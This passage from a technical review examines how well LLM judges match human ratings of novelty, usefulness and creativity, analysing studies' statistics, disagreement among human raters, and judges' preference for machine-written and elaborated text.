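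The design may have exaggerated the models' preference for machine-written questions. In the main experiment, the judge's highest score among five machine-written questions was compared with its score for one published question. If the judge scored all six at random with no ties, a machine-written question would score highest five times out of six, or 83%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored GPT-5.5's best question above the published one in 82% of the 50 cases. Its scores were not random, since it gave weaker generators far fewer wins across the whole benchmark. Still, a fair test would compare one machine-written question with one published question.

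The experts described many of GPT-5.5's questions as narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. This suggests that the judges failed to notice when a question addressed a real gap in the literature but was still an obvious next step.

### Judges that differ from experts no more than experts do

The most favourable evidence on research ideas comes from judges that read retrieved papers. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026) tested such a judge on 98 ideas about natural language processing, half written by people and half by AI, which experts in the field had scored for novelty from 1 to 10. A small closed model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote three search queries per idea. Software used these to find up to 45 papers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the idea after reading the ten papers most similar to it.

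For the 91 ideas with at least two reviews, the judge's scores differed from individual experts' scores by 1.70 points on average, while the experts' scores differed from each other by 1.73. Shen and colleagues conclude that the judge disagrees with experts no more than experts disagree with each other.

This is true, but a judge with no skill could do the same. Suppose the experts' scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and one expert's reliability is $R$. If the scores are roughly normal, two experts differ on average by

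$$2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-R}{\pi}}$$

while a judge that gives every idea the average score differs from an expert by

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

The constant judge is closer to the experts than they are to each other whenever their reliability $R$ is below 0.5. If $R$ were 0.30 and the experts differed from each other by 1.73 points, the constant judge would differ from them by about 1.46. These experts' reliability is probably low, because two of them agreed on whether an idea scored above 5 only 57% of the time.

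The correlations are better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.41 with the experts' mean scores, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.56. A judge that gave every idea the same score would show no correlation, so Claude's scores reflected some difference between the ideas that the experts' scores also reflected. That difference may partly have been whether a human or an AI produced the idea. If the experts tended to score the AI ideas higher or lower than the human ones, a judge could gain some correlation just by telling the two groups apart.

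*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports still higher agreement on a much smaller sample. Three PhD students and GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, scored 20 NLP ideas for novelty. They scored each idea once against eight specific papers, using the RINoBench rubric, and once against the wider literature, using a web search.

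| Novelty compared with | Judge and mean of three students | Two students, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Eight supplied papers | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Wider literature | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because only the first uses an average of three people. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a fourth student as noisy as the others would correlate with the mean at about 0.54 when novelty is judged against the supplied papers, and at 0.22 when it is judged against the wider literature. The judge's correlations were higher in both cases, but with 20 ideas the 95% confidence interval for its 0.68 runs from about 0.34 to 0.86.

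Both the judge and the students agreed more when they knew which papers to compare the idea with. The sample is too small to be sure, but the result makes sense, since everyone is then comparing the idea with the same work. The question is also easier for a small model, because the prompt contains all the knowledge it needs.

### Where the disagreement between studies comes from

The studies differ greatly in how far apart their ideas are in novelty. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at $r$ with reviewers' scores across all the papers submitted to a conference, and both sets of scores are roughly normal. For two papers drawn at random, the chance that the judge prefers the same one as the reviewers is

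$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A judge whose scores correlate with reviewers' scores at $r$ = 0.40 picks the paper they rated higher in 63% of random pairs. If one paper comes from the reviewers' top tenth and the other from their bottom tenth, the same judge is right about 86% of the time. Sternlicht and colleagues used only papers from the two ends, and their best judge looks good with the standard prompt. Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses about the same research puzzle, however close their scores, excluding ties. When asked to compare the hypotheses directly, o4-mini Deep Research was right 61% of the time, which is the accuracy that a correlation of 0.35 would give on random pairs. Differences in the range of ideas compared therefore explain some of the apparent conflict between strong and weak results.

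The human raters were also answering different questions. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* found a correlation of only 0.159 between its judge's scores and those of ICLR 2024 reviewers, and the highest for any model it tried was 0.234, for GPT-4o. But the reviewers had scored each paper's "contribution", which depends on importance and results as well as novelty, and the judge read only the introduction. The judge distinguished accepted from rejected papers with 54% accuracy, but the study had matched them on soundness and presentation, which removed many of the differences that would normally help a judge tell them apart.

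In Bao and colleagues' survey, the author of the paper behind each hypothesis rated it. Authors rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel, and the judge didn't normally see the authors' own hypotheses. Adding them to the prompt helped in most cases, but it lowered o4-mini Deep Research's agreement with the authors on novelty.

Studies differed in whether they removed cases on which people disagreed. Sternlicht and colleagues kept only cases where no reviewer disputed the majority, and Schopf and Färber dropped papers whose scores were more than a point apart. Bao and colleagues kept every usable rating, each from a single scientist. To estimate how noisy one rater is, they used 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that two reviewers preferred the same paper in a pair 61% of the time. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.34 between individual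 reviewers. If the scientists in the survey were equally noisy, even a perfect judge would have correlated with them at only about 0.58, and a judge with a correlation of 0.35 reached 60% of that maximum.

Removing contested cases cannot explain the poor results on RINoBench, where the reviewers agreed closely. The choice of statistic matters most there, because macro-F1 and mean error penalise a judge for putting its scores in the wrong part of the scale, even if it ranks the ideas well. Shen and colleagues' average difference instead rewards a judge for giving scores near the middle of the scale, even if it ranks the ideas badly.

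A large model's ratings of the novelty of research ideas probably correlate with experts' at around 0.3 to 0.5 under a reasonable prompt, and more strongly when the model and the experts compare each idea with the same few papers. There is no such figure for small open models. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.43 across six qualities in Liu and colleagues' study of research proposals, and a small model would probably do worse. At a correlation of 0.25, it would pick the more novel of two random ideas only 58% of the time, but about 74% of the time if one idea came from the top tenth and the other from the bottom tenth. Such a model could help remove the weakest ideas from a long list if a few wrong rejections are acceptable, but it would be almost useless for choosing between two good ones.

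## Judging usefulness

A judge can check whether an idea is novel by comparing it with earlier work. Usefulness is harder to judge because it depends on who would use the idea, for what purpose and with what resources. If the prompt is only "How useful is this idea?", the judge has to guess all three.

### Useful, feasible and valuable

Take a proposal to save water by flushing the toilets in an old apartment block with used shower water. On a scale from 1 to 5, a sensible rater could give it four different scores:

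| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is it useful for saving water? | 5 | Toilets use a large share of a household's water |
| Is it feasible? | 2 | Every bathroom would need a second set of pipes |
| Is it valuable to the owner? | 1 | Water is cheap there, so the pipes would never pay for themselves |
| Is it valuable to a city in a long drought? | 4 | The city would otherwise have to ration water |

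A sign asking tenants to take shorter showers might get 2 for saving water and 5 for feasibility. A rater who averages the two scores would give it 3.5, the same as an idea that gets 5 for saving water and 2 for feasibility.

Studies of usefulness differ on whether feasibility counts. Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Evaluating Creativity*, included feasibility by asking people how "useful, effective, or practical" each idea was. The utility scores in *Breaking Homogeneity* also combine feasibility and usefulness. Bao and colleagues asked scientists about feasibility separately, and their question about willingness to pursue a hypothesis comes closer to measuring value.

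Skill at judging one quality may not carry over to another. When Bao and colleagues trained models on scientists' ratings of only one quality (novelty, feasibility or probability), each model predicted the other two poorly. A good prompt therefore specifies the user, the purpose and any limits, and includes a separate question about feasibility.

### How much usefulness counts with people

Lloyd-Cox and colleagues tested how much usefulness affects people's judgements of creativity. They showed 121 people 48 uses for a table or a shoe, and ten real proposals for reviving cities in economic decline. Each person rated the ideas from 1 to 7 for novelty and usefulness, and only then learned that they would also rate creativity. After standardising each person's ratings, Lloyd-Cox and colleagues estimated two weights per person for each kind of idea:

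$$\text{creativity} = b_N \times \text{novelty} + b_U \times \text{usefulness} + \text{error}$$

If $b_U$ is 0.24, an idea that is one standard deviation more useful than another, and equally novel, gets a creativity rating 0.24 standard deviations higher. The average weights were:

| Kind of idea | Novelty weight | Usefulness weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for a table or a shoe | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Proposals for cities | 0.38 | 0.24 |

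Novelty counted more than usefulness for both kinds of idea, but the gap was much smaller for the proposals. In a second analysis, which fitted all the ratings in one model, the two usefulness weights differed by 0.35, about twice what the table implies. That would make the weight for everyday uses slightly negative. In both analyses, usefulness did little or nothing to make a new use for an everyday object, such as a shoe, seem creative.

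An LLM judge could therefore ignore usefulness and still match people's creativity ratings on the Alternative Uses Task. Such a judge would probably do worse on proposals that someone might carry out. There were only ten proposals, all chosen from competition entries, so the weights could be quite different for real projects in general.

In Bao and colleagues' survey, a hypothesis's probability of being true had a weight of 0.31 in scientists' willingness to pursue it, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A judge that scored only novelty would therefore miss most of what made these scientists want to pursue an idea.

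### One judge's utility scores

*Breaking Homogeneity*, a September 2026 study of how personas affect a model's ideas, has the most direct comparison of novelty and usefulness scores from one judge. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, is too large to count as a small open model. It scored 139 valid Alternative Uses answers for originality, utility and surprise after two people had rated the same answers.

| Quality | Spearman, judge and mean of two raters | Spearman, judge and one rater (average) | Spearman, between the raters | ICC, judge and mean | ICC, between the raters |
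|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Utility | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Surprise | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

According to the study, the judge agreed most with people on originality, where its correlation with the two raters' mean score was 95% of the raters' correlation with each other. This comparison favors the judge because only its correlation uses an average of two raters. When the judge was compared with one rater at a time, its correlation was 86% of that between the raters on originality, 74% on utility and 64% on surprise.

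The judge's rankings matched the raters' more closely for originality than for utility, but this lead disappeared when the study included eight more answers, some of which the raters had marked as invalid. The Spearman correlation was then 0.58 for utility and 0.56 for originality.

The gap between originality and utility is clearer in the ICC, and originality still had the higher ICC with the extra answers included. This ICC measures consistency, so the judge being too generous or too harsh overall cannot explain the low figure for utility. The judge more likely spread its utility scores differently from the raters. A researcher could use these scores to sort ideas by utility, but should be wary of a cut-off such as "keep everything above 3".

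*Beyond One Path* (2026) had an LLM judge score AI agents' attempts to use tools in interactive scenarios. On 296 attempts, the judge agreed with people most on groundedness and elaboration and least on originality. Groundedness, presumably whether an attempt fits the situation, is closer to feasibility than to value. The prompt includes the scene and the available tools, so groundedness may be easier to judge than whether an idea would benefit a stranger.

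*Evaluating Creativity: Can LLMs Be Good Evaluators in Creative Writing Tasks?* (Kim and Oh, 2025) also included usefulness among its six criteria. Eight people with at least a master's degree in English literature scored 400 stories on a scale from 1 to 3. Two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored the same stories at eight temperatures and with eight personas. Kim and Oh found that the models were more consistent than the people. The people never all agreed on a story's usefulness, and they generally scored usefulness higher than the models did.

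But agreement between eight runs of one model shows that the model is consistent with itself, not that it agrees with people. The usefulness criterion also fits stories poorly, because it gives the top score to ideas that would greatly improve "the user's life", and a story has no obvious user.

### What six models count as creative

Researchers who ask for a single creativity score leave the judge to decide how much usefulness matters. Lyu and colleagues investigated this in a three-step study published in July 2026. In the first step, six models rated the importance of 26 standards that people use to judge creative ideas. The standards cover seven dimensions, including novelty, usefulness and social or market context.

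Lyu and colleagues report that the models, on average, treated 17 of the 26 standards as important. They counted a standard as important only if the 95% confidence interval around its average rating lay entirely above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Seventeen standards have averages above 4, but only 11 have published intervals that lie entirely above it.

The choice of rule matters most for usefulness. Three of its five standards (variety, functionality and ease of use) have averages above 4, but only variety passes the stated rule. Feasibility fails under both rules. Novelty contributes the most standards under either rule. All eight of its standards have averages above 4, and seven pass the stated rule. The three standards for artistry, joy and experience also pass the stated rule.

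In the second step, the models rated 1,103 ideas for creativity. Their average rating correlated at 0.50 with the mean of three trained raters, and their individual results were:

| Model | Important standards, out of 26 | Average importance of usefulness (1 to 7) | Correlation with human mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20 | 4.85 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 20 | 4.74 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14 | 4.20 | 0.46 |
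| ERNIE 3.5-8K | 14 | 3.66 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 3.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 3.73 | 0.41 |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that models with broader standards follow human ratings more closely. The pattern is clear, but it rests on only six models, which differ in many other ways. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast also gave novelty the highest importance ratings, so the table can't show that attention to usefulness made them better judges. Averaging all six models did no better than using GPT-4.1 mini alone.

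In the third step, Lyu and colleagues tested whether information about a product's market or reputation changes its creativity rating. They gave 1,195 people a description of one of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some descriptions had an extra sentence about the product's brand, mass-market position, fashionability, social approval or credibility. The extra sentence raised people's ratings by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, but the models' by only 0.01.

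| Added information | Change in people's ratings | Change in models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fashionability | +0.33 | +0.01 |
| Brand | +0.29 | +0.01 |
| Mass market | +0.16 | −0.03 |

People and models didn't differ significantly for social approval or credibility. The largest effect was only a third of a point, and it may be somewhat inflated because Lyu and colleagues excluded people who had read an extra sentence but couldn't identify it afterwards, which left the more attentive readers.

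A researcher may want a judge to ignore a famous brand when rating how original an idea is, but this is more of a problem when predicting whether a product would sell, since brand and fashion directly affect sales. All the ratings were of overall creativity, so the experiments don't show how well any of the six models judges usefulness, and none of the six was a small open model.

### Business ideas and experts who disagree

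*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open judge on several parts of usefulness. Language models generated 307 product ideas from patents in language technology, computer science and materials chemistry, and experts with at least five years' experience in the field scored the ideas on six qualities. The table shows how much the experts agreed with each other in two of the fields, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement.

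| Quality | Language technology | Materials chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity (feasibility) | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness (novelty) | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Need validity (whether users need it) | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Market size | 0.48 | 0.08 |

The experts agreed moderately on novelty, but no better than chance on whether a product was feasible or whether anyone needed it. Apart from novelty, they reached similar agreement only on market size in language technology. When experts disagree this much, no single set of scores can closely match all of them.

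The design probably lowered some of these figures. Experts stopped scoring an idea if it was too vague, which removed some of the weakest ideas. The remaining ideas varied less, which tends to lower alpha. Alpha also falls when one expert scores more strictly than another, even if both rank the ideas in the same order.

Hirota and colleagues argue that the experts agreed more on which ideas were good than on exact scores. For each pair of experts, they listed the ideas that each expert had scored above their own median, then divided the number of ideas on both lists by the number on at least one. This measure doesn't correct for chance. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would get about 0.33, and some of the published figures are only 0.33 to 0.43.

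The judges were four Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion parameters, two with 30 billion and one with 235 billion. When given only the rubric, their agreement (alpha) with the experts was near zero on many of the qualities, and size alone didn't fix this. The experts' disagreement with each other suggests that one reason is that a model given no examples has no information about how strict a particular expert is. Its alpha may therefore be near zero even if it ranks the ideas fairly well.

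Most model judges scored closer to an expert when they were shown examples of that expert's earlier scores than when they were shown examples from other experts. The difference was greater for larger models, so a 4-billion-parameter judge may benefit less from seeing the same expert's scores.

### Useful to the person who searched

Studies of web search avoid part of this problem because the person who needed the information rates its usefulness. *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (Dewan, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) used three search logs in which people had rated the pages they opened on a scale from 0 to 3. The language models tested as judges included two small open ones, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each judge was given a page's title and summary, along with information about the search, such as how long the person stayed on the page. It scored pages either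 one at a time or together with the rest of the search session. The table gives Spearman correlations with the searchers' ratings.

| Judge | What it saw | KDD'19 log | QRef log | SIGIR16 log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | One page | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Whole session | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One page | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Whole session | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
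| Llama 3.3 70B | One page | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Whole session | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Seeing the whole session helped the smallest model on all three logs, the 8-billion-parameter model on two, and the largest on one. More context can therefore make up for some of a small model's weakness.

People who hadn't done the search weren't good at judging usefulness either. On the SIGIR16 log, outside annotators' scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with the searchers' own ratings. Llama 3.1 8B reached a similar correlation, 0.36, when given the whole session, but its scores differed from the searchers' by an average of 1.16 points, compared with 0.92 for the annotators.

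The comparison also favors the models because the prompt included the searchers' own satisfaction ratings for the query and the task, information that outside annotators often lack. A linear regression that used viewing times and positions in the search, but none of the text, scored 0.30. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.29 when it was given one page at a time, so its score doesn't show that it understood what made a page useful.

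*Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (2025) describes another method, CLUE, and reports that it judged usefulness more accurately than outside annotators. In Dewan and colleagues' comparison on SIGIR16, the two versions of CLUE had correlations of 0.37 and 0.38, barely above the annotators' 0.35. *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation* (2025) found low to moderate agreement overall, with better results for larger models and shorter sessions.

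Searchers can rate a web page after using it, whereas people usually rate an idea before anyone has tried it. The web page results still suggest that the prompt should describe the user's situation, and that a human panel without that information is a weak standard for usefulness.

### Is usefulness easier or harder than novelty?

Usefulness should arguably be easier than novelty for a small model to judge, because judging novelty takes knowledge of what already exists, while common sense is enough to see that a paper umbrella will leak. Some evidence fits this. Qwen3.6-27B ranked everyday uses about as well by utility as by originality, and the large models in Bao and colleagues' survey came closest to scientists when judging the probability that a hypothesis was true.

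The opposite argument is that usefulness depends on facts that aren't in the text, such as a user's budget or what they have already tried. Three findings support this. The business experts disagreed about need, the outside annotators did poorly on web pages, and in the counterspeech study Qwen2.5-7B followed experts moderately well on coherence but not at all on whether anyone should post the reply.

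Both arguments can be right, because they concern different meanings of usefulness. General knowledge is enough to judge whether a brick could hold a door open, but whether a company should build a product depends on that company and its customers. Judging feasibility takes common sense for everyday objects but specialist knowledge for patents and research proposals. In Liu and colleagues' study, soundness, which is close to feasibility, was the hardest quality to agree on, both for the experts and for every judge.

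There is very little evidence on small open models. Researchers have tested prompted models only on business ideas (Qwen3-4B), web pages (the two small Llama models) and counterspeech (Qwen2.5-7B and a few others). Usefulness means something different for each set of texts, and none consists of everyday ideas. Bao and colleagues' Qwen3-14B learned to judge novelty, feasibility and probability together as well as separate models trained on each one, but only after training on thousands of scientists' ratings.

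A small judge would probably do best on everyday ideas. If it trails Qwen3.6-27B on utility by about as much as small models seem to trail on other qualities, its correlation with human utility ratings might be between 0.4 and 0.5. This is a guess based on a larger model and other tasks. There isn't enough evidence to make even a guess for business or research ideas, where the first thing to measure is whether human raters agree with each other.

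## Preference for machine-written and elaborate text

Most correlations between judges and people measure how well a judge ranks items of one kind. But researchers often use a judge to compare groups, such as when they test whether people or a model had better ideas. A judge that ranks the items within each group just as people do can still get that comparison wrong if it rewards polish, length or detail more than people do and one group's items are more polished, longer or more detailed.

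Suppose a judge scores six stories, three written by people and three by a model. It gives the human-written stories the same scores as human raters do, but it scores each machine-written story one point higher than the raters do because of the story's polish.

| Story | Author | Human mean | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | person | 2 | 2 |
| B | person | 3 | 3 |
| C | person | 4 | 4 |
| D | model | 2 | 3 |
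| E | model | 3 | 4 |
| F | model | 4 | 5 |

The human raters found the two groups of stories equally good, but the judge scores the model's stories a full point higher on average. Its correlation with the human raters is still high, at 1.00 within each group and 0.85 across all six stories. A researcher who keeps every story that the judge scores 4 or more will keep two by the model and one by a person. With the human raters' scores, the researcher would have kept one of each.

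Real judges can also rank texts equally well within each of two groups. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemma-3, score 200 short Persian literary texts, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5. For originality, the average Spearman correlation with five human raters was 0.40 in both halves. For overall creativity, it was 0.34 for the human texts and 0.20 for the machine texts. These correlations don't show whether the judges scored one half too high.

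### Two hundred stories and one judge

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) also compared the averages. The study used 100 stories people had posted on a Reddit writing forum and 100 more that five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote from other prompts on the forum. Without knowing who had written the stories, 115 people, mostly native Italian speakers, rated them from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. The judge was Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, five times the 14-billion limit for a small model. The table gives the average scores for six of the qualities.

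| Quality | People, human stories | People, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People rated the machine stories significantly higher on elaboration and authenticity, and saw no significant difference on the other qualities. The judge, Llama-3.3, rated the machine stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. Tutone and colleagues call this a self-preference bias, but Llama-3.3 wrote none of the stories, so the preference must be for machine writing in general or for some feature that it tends to have.

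The usefulness scores are hard to interpret because the judge was supposed to rate whether each story was a valid response to the prompt, but was given only the story. The published standard errors imply that its usefulness scores for the machine stories had a standard deviation of about 1.7, the largest possible on a 1-to-5 scale with an average of 4.07. The judge must therefore have given nearly every machine story either a 1 or a 5. Scoring without the prompt might well produce this pattern.

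The judge was also poor at ranking the human stories against each other. Its scores for novelty, usefulness, surprise and effectiveness did not correlate significantly with people's scores. The correlation was highest for elaboration, with a Kendall's tau of 0.31, and was 0.23 for overall creativity. Tau is usually lower than Pearson's correlation, and for normally distributed scores a tau of 0.31 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.47.

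Noise in the human ratings explains some of the judge's weak agreement with them, because each story had only 2.2 ratings on average. If a single rater's reliability were 0.30, the ceiling for a Pearson correlation would be about 0.70. The judge's results were well below that, especially for surprise, where tau was 0.01.

### When every score is a 5

On six of the 11 qualities, including originality and creativity, the judge gave every machine story a 5. Because these scores don't vary, their correlation with human ratings is undefined rather than zero. Pearson's formula divides zero by zero, and Kendall's tau fails because every pair is a tie. People's ratings of these stories did vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 for creativity.

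Scores at the top of the scale also hide differences between groups. The judge gave human stories an average of 4.90 for creativity, so it could rate machine stories at most 0.10 points higher, which it did. People's gap was almost the same, at 0.11, but because the judge's gap could not have been larger, these averages don't show whether it is biased.

The instructions may have encouraged high scores, because they defined a 5 as clear, strong evidence of the quality, and almost any competent story shows clear evidence of some originality. But other judges also score near the top under other prompts. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges scoring one response at a time gave mostly high scores, with many ties. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored the response GPT-4 preferred higher than the other in only 50.1% of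 pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2.5 did so in 16.9%.

Not every model does this. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 judges with 30 and 235 billion parameters gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems a score near 10 out of 10, while GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B used much more of the scale, so the choice of model mattered more than its size. Tiwari's small judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, also gave high scores, though a high average does less harm than a lack of variation.

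### Experts and other readers disagree

In Tutone and colleagues' study, people were nearly neutral between human and machine stories. In other studies, people strongly preferred one or the other, and which one depended on who was reading. For *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) asked 60 people and 60 models to write stories of up to five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, called experts in the paper, rated all 431 valid stories. Ninety-six non-experts rated 273 of them, with five ratings per story. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 also rated all the stories, and the table gives the average of the three.

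| Raters | Originality, human stories | Originality, machine stories | Effectiveness, human stories | Effectiveness, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.96 | 2.70 | 3.87 | 2.17 |
| Non-experts | 2.48 | 3.47 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| LLM judges | 2.33 | 4.22 | 2.86 | 4.14 |

The experts rated the human stories 1.26 points higher on originality than the machine stories. The non-experts rated the machine stories 0.99 points higher, and the LLM judges rated them 1.89 points higher. The LLM judges also barely distinguished between creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness, since their ratings of these qualities all correlated with each other at 0.92 or more.

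Ismayilzada and colleagues then tested which features of a story predicted its creativity ratings. The best predictor of the experts' ratings was how much a story differed in meaning from the others written with the same three words. The non-experts and the LLM judges instead gave lower ratings to stories that differed more, and this difference was the strongest predictor of the LLM judges' ratings. The non-experts and the LLM judges also gave higher ratings to stories with a greater number of distinct words, a count that mostly measures length.

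Length may not have caused the high ratings, because the analysis pooled human and machine stories, and the machine stories were both longer and more alike. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in the machine stories. A rater who preferred machine stories for any reason would appear to reward length and penalise difference.

The experts' preference may also come partly from how much they read. Each expert read all 431 stories, while a non-expert read about 14. After hundreds of stories, the repeated phrases and themes would make the machine-written ones seem stale even to a reader with no training. The experts also had to guess whether a person or a model had written each story, and were right 94% of the time. If they disliked machine writing as such, their ratings would be biased too.

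Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a cleaner comparison because readers weren't told who wrote the excerpts they were judging. 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers chose between pairs of excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by a model, both imitating the same well-known author. When the models were given only a prompt, the reported odds ratios imply that the trained readers chose the model's excerpt for writing quality about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%.

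How often readers prefer machine text also depends on which texts they compare. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, analysed five collections of stories with ratings from 101 readers. Business students preferred the machine text in 57.6% of comparisons, while literary experts did so in 2.2%. But the students compared machine-written film synopses with synopses by average writers, and the experts compared machine stories with stories from *The New Yorker*, so some of the gap must come from differences in the human writing rather than in the readers.

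No judge can match both groups, so a researcher has to decide whose ratings count before measuring agreement. For novelty, the best raters are people who know the work an idea is supposed to differ from, whether or not they have a professional title. For usefulness, they are the people who would use the idea. General readers are a reasonable standard for a product meant for the general public, but their individual ratings can be very noisy. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, general readers' agreement with each other on the writing quality of the prompted excerpts had a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers.

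### How much of the preference is elaboration?

Stories differ in many ways at once, so the effect of elaboration is easier to isolate in Alternative Uses answers, which a researcher can cut down to their central idea and score again. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) did this with 4,813 Italian answers about uses for a shoe and a fork. Of these, 81 students wrote 1,265 and ChatGPT-4o wrote the rest. For example, a long answer about filling a shoe with sand, pebbles and a tiny rake would become "portable Zen garden".

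Two trained human raters scored the full answers for originality from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. Domanti and colleagues compared these scores with those from ChatGPT-4o and from OCSAI and CLAUS, two specialised scorers trained on human ratings. CLAUS is built on XLM-RoBERTa, an openly released 2019 model that is small by current standards, but CLAUS isn't a prompted judge.

Domanti and colleagues split the students into a more and a less creative half, using each rater's own scores, and compared ChatGPT-4o with each half. All three automatic scorers rated ChatGPT-4o's full answers above those of both halves. When they rated only the core ideas, the more creative half scored higher than ChatGPT-4o, though only marginally for OCSAI. Domanti and colleagues conclude that the preference for machine answers disappeared.

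That conclusion is too strong, because each rater had picked the students who formed the more creative half. It is fairer to compare ChatGPT-4o with all the students by averaging the two halves. This gives roughly these differences, where a positive number means ChatGPT-4o's answers were rated higher.

| Rater | Full answers | Core ideas only |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained people | −0.05 | not rated |
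| OCSAI | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| CLAUS | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +0.77 | −0.35 |

Elaboration seems to explain all of CLAUS's preference for machine-written ideas but only about a third of OCSAI's. ChatGPT-4o's preference reversed. Domanti and colleagues also review earlier studies with conflicting results on OCSAI. In one, adjusting for the number of characters greatly reduced its preference for answers written with ChatGPT's help. In another, OCSAI still preferred machine-written ideas after they were shortened to their core content.

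Shortening an answer can also remove part of the idea. The students' answers hardly changed, while ChatGPT-4o's lost whole clauses, some of which may have contained what was original. The human raters did not score the shortened answers, and their scores might have fallen too. The experiment therefore shows that elaboration strongly affects these scorers, but not that it affects them more than it affects human raters.

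OCSAI's apparent agreement with people also depended on whose answers were included. Its average originality scores correlated with human ratings at 0.59 for the students' answers, but at only 0.28 for all answers combined. A preference for one group can lower a pooled correlation, but so can a lack of variation in the human scores, and 98% of ChatGPT-4o's answers scored between 1 and 2.

People respond to length too. In *LLM Discussion* (2024), human raters gave longer answers higher elaboration scores, which is reasonable because elaboration is the amount of detail. The correlation between length and originality scores was below 0.3. Modarres and colleagues found that the number of different content words in a text correlated at 0.67 with people's elaboration ratings, a higher correlation than that of the strongest LLM judge they tested. Elaboration is therefore a poor test of a judge's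 understanding, even though Tutone and colleagues got their best correlation on it.

Judges vary a lot in how they treat length when they score overall quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions. Three judges, including a Llama model, preferred the longer versions, Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers, with the largest value being 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. They warn that this result comes from one rubric and one way of measuring length. It is still evidence that not every current judge rewards long answers.

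### Perhaps machine text is simply better

A judge that scores machine text higher may be right, since human readers sometimes prefer it too. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to prefer scientific passages that a model had rewritten, especially when judging clarity and excitement. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. When judging quality, trained readers chose its excerpts over the human writers' 58% of the time, and general readers did so 70% of the time.

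To separate bias from a real difference, a researcher can have people and the judge score the same texts from both groups without knowing their source. If $\bar{j}$ is the judge's average, $\bar{h}$ the human average, and $M$ and $H$ stand for machine and human texts, the judge's extra preference for machine text is

$$(\bar{j}_M - \bar{j}_H) - (\bar{h}_M - \bar{h}_H)$$

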